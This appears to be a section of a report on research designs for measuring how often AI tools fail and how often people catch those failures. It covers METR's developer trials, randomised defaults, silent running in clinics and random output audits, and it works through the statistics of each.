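Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of the 11 that came after a failure and then a correct task. This suggests that a failure makes people more careful only briefly, which would shorten the cautious phase of the feedback loop between reliance and incidents. But the second figure comes from six people, and over the whole experiment participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether the visible failure came before or after, so the pattern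 needs a larger test.

The share of errors fixed also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a catch rate depends heavily on which errors the investigator plants. Suppose people catch 8% of one kind of error and 75% of another, and that 80% of a tool's real failures are the first kind and 20% are the second. The true catch rate is about 21%, but an experiment that planted equal numbers of each would give about 42%. Investigators can reduce this bias by copying real failures and planting each kind about as often as it occurs.

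### METR's second trial

Planted errors show how many failures people catch, but not whether they would be better off without the tool. To find that out, researchers can randomly assign people or tasks to one group that uses AI and another that doesn't, so that habits and task difficulty differ between the groups only by chance.

The research organisation METR has run two such trials with experienced open-source programmers. In the first, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The second began in August 2025, and METR (2026) reported its results the following February. It covered 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The developers chose tasks from their own projects and described each one before learning whether they could use AI for it.

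| Developers in the second trial | Change in time per task with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both margins include zero change. METR also considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

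Withholding such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other 30, for an average saving of 25% per task. If the developer submits only the first 70, even a perfectly randomised trial will show a saving of 10%. Random assignment makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, but it can't correct for tasks that nobody submitted.

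After assignment, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, working without AI would look faster than it was. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from working without AI.

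METR proposed six options. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more developers would comply. It could give everyone fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit. It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but more developers might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise. The other three options were to study records of ordinary use, design better questionnaires and test AI agents on their own.

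Questionnaires are cheap but unreliable. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) noted that developers in the first trial had overestimated how much time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. It also warned that randomised trials may become more expensive, because the extra effort of doing tasks without AI keeps growing.

### What carries over to safety

METR's trials measured speed, so they don't estimate how often AI-written code caused harm. But a safety trial in which people had to give up AI for some of their work would probably have the same problem with missing tasks, and the direction of the bias would be harder to predict. If people withheld the tasks that AI does best, the trial would overestimate the tool's failure rate, which would raise the estimate of harm. But people may also check AI least on these tasks, in which case leaving them out would make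 the trial overestimate the catch rate too, which would lower the estimate of harm.

A safety trial also needs far more data than a trial that measures task time, because every task takes time but few cause harm. If 1% of tasks cause harm without AI and 2% do with it, a trial needs about 2,300 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, it needs about 23,500 in each.

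Researchers can avoid some refusals by giving a new tool to people who don't have it yet, instead of taking a familiar one away. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combines three experiments in which companies gave a random subset of their developers access to an AI coding assistant. Data from 4,867 developers suggest that using the assistant increased completed tasks by about 26%, with a margin of error from roughly 6% to 46%. This approach works only while a company can still find people without the tool.

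A trial in Kenya measured harm directly. According to ReachMD, a medical education site, it randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda Health clinics to use a record system with or without AI Consult, a tool that comments on their notes during a visit. Treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the AI and 2.0% without it, which was not a measurable difference. But independent doctors who graded the notes judged that clinicians with the AI had made better diagnoses and treatment plans, according to Michigan Public (2026).

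Treatment failure is the more important outcome, and the trial counted every failure, including those that had nothing to do with the AI, so no one had to decide whether to blame the tool or the clinician. But we can't tell from the trial whether the AI rarely affected patients or prevented about as many failures as it caused. These possibilities call for different responses, and telling them apart requires separately measuring the AI's errors and how many of them the clinicians caught.

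### Randomising a default

A company can randomise something that influences how closely people check a tool, instead of telling them how closely to check it. For example, suppose a coding assistant can either apply its changes immediately or open each one for review. The company randomly assigns each new user one of these settings as the default, which users can change.

| Default setting | Sessions with light checking | Sessions that cause harm |
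|---|---|---|
| Apply changes immediately | 60% | 3.0% |
| Open changes for review | 30% | 2.4% |

The effect of light checking is the difference in harm divided by the difference in reliance:

(3.0% − 2.4%) / (60% − 30%) = 0.6 / 30 = 0.02

In every 1,000 sessions, the first default produces 300 more lightly checked sessions and 6 more harmful ones. If the default affects harm only through checking, those 6 must come from the 300 sessions whose checking it changed. Moving a session from full to light checking therefore raises its risk of harm by 6 in 300, or 2 percentage points.

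The formula compares everyone who received one default with everyone who received the other, regardless of what they then did, so it works even if people check hard tasks differently from easy ones.

Kang (2026), in *Causal Inference*, illustrates the approach with a 1984 study of smoking in pregnancy. Researchers couldn't ethically tell women to smoke, so they gave a random group extra information and support to help them quit, and recorded who smoked and their babies' birth weights. A company worried about assigning users to a riskier default could likewise keep its normal setting for one group and encourage the other to check more.

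The estimate depends on several assumptions, which *Framework for Instrumental Variables* and Kang set out in more general form:

- The company assigns the default at random and counts users under the default they received, even if they later change it.
- The default makes a real difference to how people check.
- The default affects harm only by changing how people check.
- Nobody does the opposite of what the default encourages, such as checking less because the review screen annoys them.
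- One user's default doesn't affect harm in another user's sessions, as it might if they worked on the same code.

The company can test the second assumption with its logs, but the third is harder to defend. Suppose the review screen also makes users stop giving the assistant risky tasks, and this alone lowers harm by 0.2 percentage points. Checking would then account for only 0.4 points of the difference, and its true effect would be about 1.3 points instead of 2.

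*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports an experiment in which 72 doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. A randomly assigned group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, produced by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. This is good evidence that the benchmark accuracy and ratings together helped. But doctors may have simply learned from the ratings which advice was wrong, so dividing the gain by any change in how much they checked would overstate the effect of checking.

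Changing trust can violate the third assumption too. Suppose that after six months, many users who started with light checking have switched to full review after a bad experience. Their group now has 40% light checking and 2.7% harm, while the other group still has 30% light checking and has 2.4% harm. The formula gives an effect of 3 percentage points. But some of the extra harm may come from bugs that users let through months earlier, when more of them were checking lightly. The company should trace each harmful failure to the session that caused it, and compare harm and checking over the same sessions.

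Even when all the assumptions hold, the result applies only to sessions in which the default changed how closely people checked. In the example, that is 30% of sessions, while another 30% would get light checking under either default and 40% would get full checking under either. Imbens and Angrist (1994) called this kind of result a local average treatment effect. It leaves out users who would check lightly under either default, and their risk could be quite different.

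The method also needs a lot of data because dividing by 0.3 more than triples the margin of error. With 10,000 independent sessions under each default, the estimate of 2 percentage points would have a confidence interval from about 0.5 to 3.5. With 2,000 under each, the interval would include zero.

Anthropic could have introduced its change of default for randomly chosen accounts a few weeks before the rest. Comparing the two groups would have shown whether the new system as a whole reduced harm, but not the value of human approval alone, because the change also added an automated check.

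### Fixed tasks and silent running

None of these experiments fully separates how often a tool fails from how people use it. Testing the tool on a fixed set of tasks is the simplest way to separate them, because users can't affect the result by growing more trusting or choosing harder work. If the developer reports the failure rate for each kind of task, anyone who knows the current mix of tasks can calculate the overall failure rate for that mix.

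METR's survey report describes such benchmarks as fairly expensive to build but cheap to rerun, and warns that they often overestimate how well AI performs in practice. They are also harder to build for agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, and that testing many steps costs much more than testing single answers. A fixed test can therefore show that one agent makes fewer errors than another on the chosen tasks, but it can't rule out serious failures outside those tasks.

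Silent running tests a tool on real cases before anyone relies on it. A hospital might have an AI system diagnose every new patient but hide the results from doctors, who work as usual. The hospital later checks the hidden diagnoses against what the patients turned out to have. The AI's diagnoses couldn't have changed anyone's treatment because no doctor saw them.

The hospital needs a more reliable way to find out the correct diagnosis than the doctors' decisions. Suppose that in 10,000 cases the AI is wrong about 300 and the doctors are wrong about 500 others, so they disagree in 800. If the hospital assumes that the doctors are always right, it will calculate a failure rate of 8% for the AI instead of 3%.

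Silent running can also continue alongside a randomised trial. In an earlier study of AI Consult in Kenya, the share of red alerts, which warn of unsafe treatment plans, fell by 10 to 15 percentage points among clinicians who used the tool but not in the control group, according to Citizen Digital's *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*. For this comparison to be possible, the tool must have assessed the control group's visits too, without showing those clinicians the alerts. The result suggests that clinicians learned from the tool, but because the tool also did the scoring, they may have learned partly to write notes that trigger fewer red alerts.

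Silent running measures failures only on the cases people bring before they trust the tool, and they may bring harder cases once they do. Silent running is also difficult with agents, because each action changes what the agent sees next. A company can run an agent in a copy of its systems, but customers and colleagues won't respond to actions that never reach them.

### Random audits

After release, a company can estimate f, c and q on users' real tasks by having experts check a random sample of outputs, whether or not anyone complained about them. Suppose reviewers examine 2,000 outputs and find 80 wrong, which gives a failure rate f of 4%. According to the logs, users stopped 60 of those 80, so the catch rate c is 75%. If the other 20 all did harm and one of them appears in the company's incident record, the reporting rate q is 5%.

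The reporting rate is the least precise of the three estimates because only 20 failures got through. Its uncertainty range is about 0.1% to 25%, compared with about 3% to 5% for the failure rate and 65% to 84% for the catch rate. The audit would have to be many times larger to show whether reporting had changed from one year to the next.

A small audit with no failures is also weak evidence. OpenAI describes an internal audit at Penda Health in which staff reviewed 100 outputs from an early version of its AI assistant and found none harmful. Even if the staff recognised every harmful output, a tool that gave harmful advice 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing this audit. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 harmless outputs in a row.

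Auditors can save effort by sampling risky outputs more heavily, as long as they also sample the rest. Suppose a safety system flags 10,000 of a tool's million outputs. Reviewers check 500 flagged outputs and find 100 harmful, then check 500 unflagged ones and find 5 harmful. That scales up to 2,000 harmful outputs among the flagged ones and 9,900 among the rest, or about 1.2% of all outputs. A study of flagged outputs alone would miss more than four fifths of the harmful ones. The calculation uses the same kind of weights as the statistical methods described earlier, but the auditors know the sampling probabilities exactly because they chose them.

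Auditors miss errors too. In the randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical language model, but the true rate may be higher because they couldn't report hallucinations they didn't notice. Better displays don't necessarily solve this problem. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new way of presenting an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

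Auditors can correct for the errors that reviewers miss by planting known errors in the audit. If the reviewers who found 80 wrong outputs also caught 80% of the planted errors, the actual number of wrong outputs was probably about 100, and the failure rate 5% instead of 4%. This again assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

The table compares the designs by what they can measure and what they cost.

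| Design | Failure rate (f) | Catch rate (c) | Reporting rate (q) | Total harm | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | No | Yes, for the kinds of error planted | No | No | Making realistic errors, replacing them regularly and keeping them from doing harm |
| Random assignment of the tool | No | No | No | Yes, as a difference between groups | Large samples, following up outcomes and paying people to work without AI |
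| Randomised default or prompt | No | No, only the effect of checking on harm | No | Yes, as a difference between defaults | Very large samples and detailed logs of how people check |
| Fixed task set | Yes, on the chosen tasks | No | No | No | Expensive to build, especially for agents, but cheap to rerun |
| Silent running | Yes, on cases from before people rely on the tool | No | No | No | Delayed use of the tool and finding the correct answers |
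| Random audit | Yes, on real tasks | Yes, if logs show what users did | Yes, if auditors match failures to incident reports | Yes, if auditors trace the outcomes | Expert time, which grows quickly when failures are rare |
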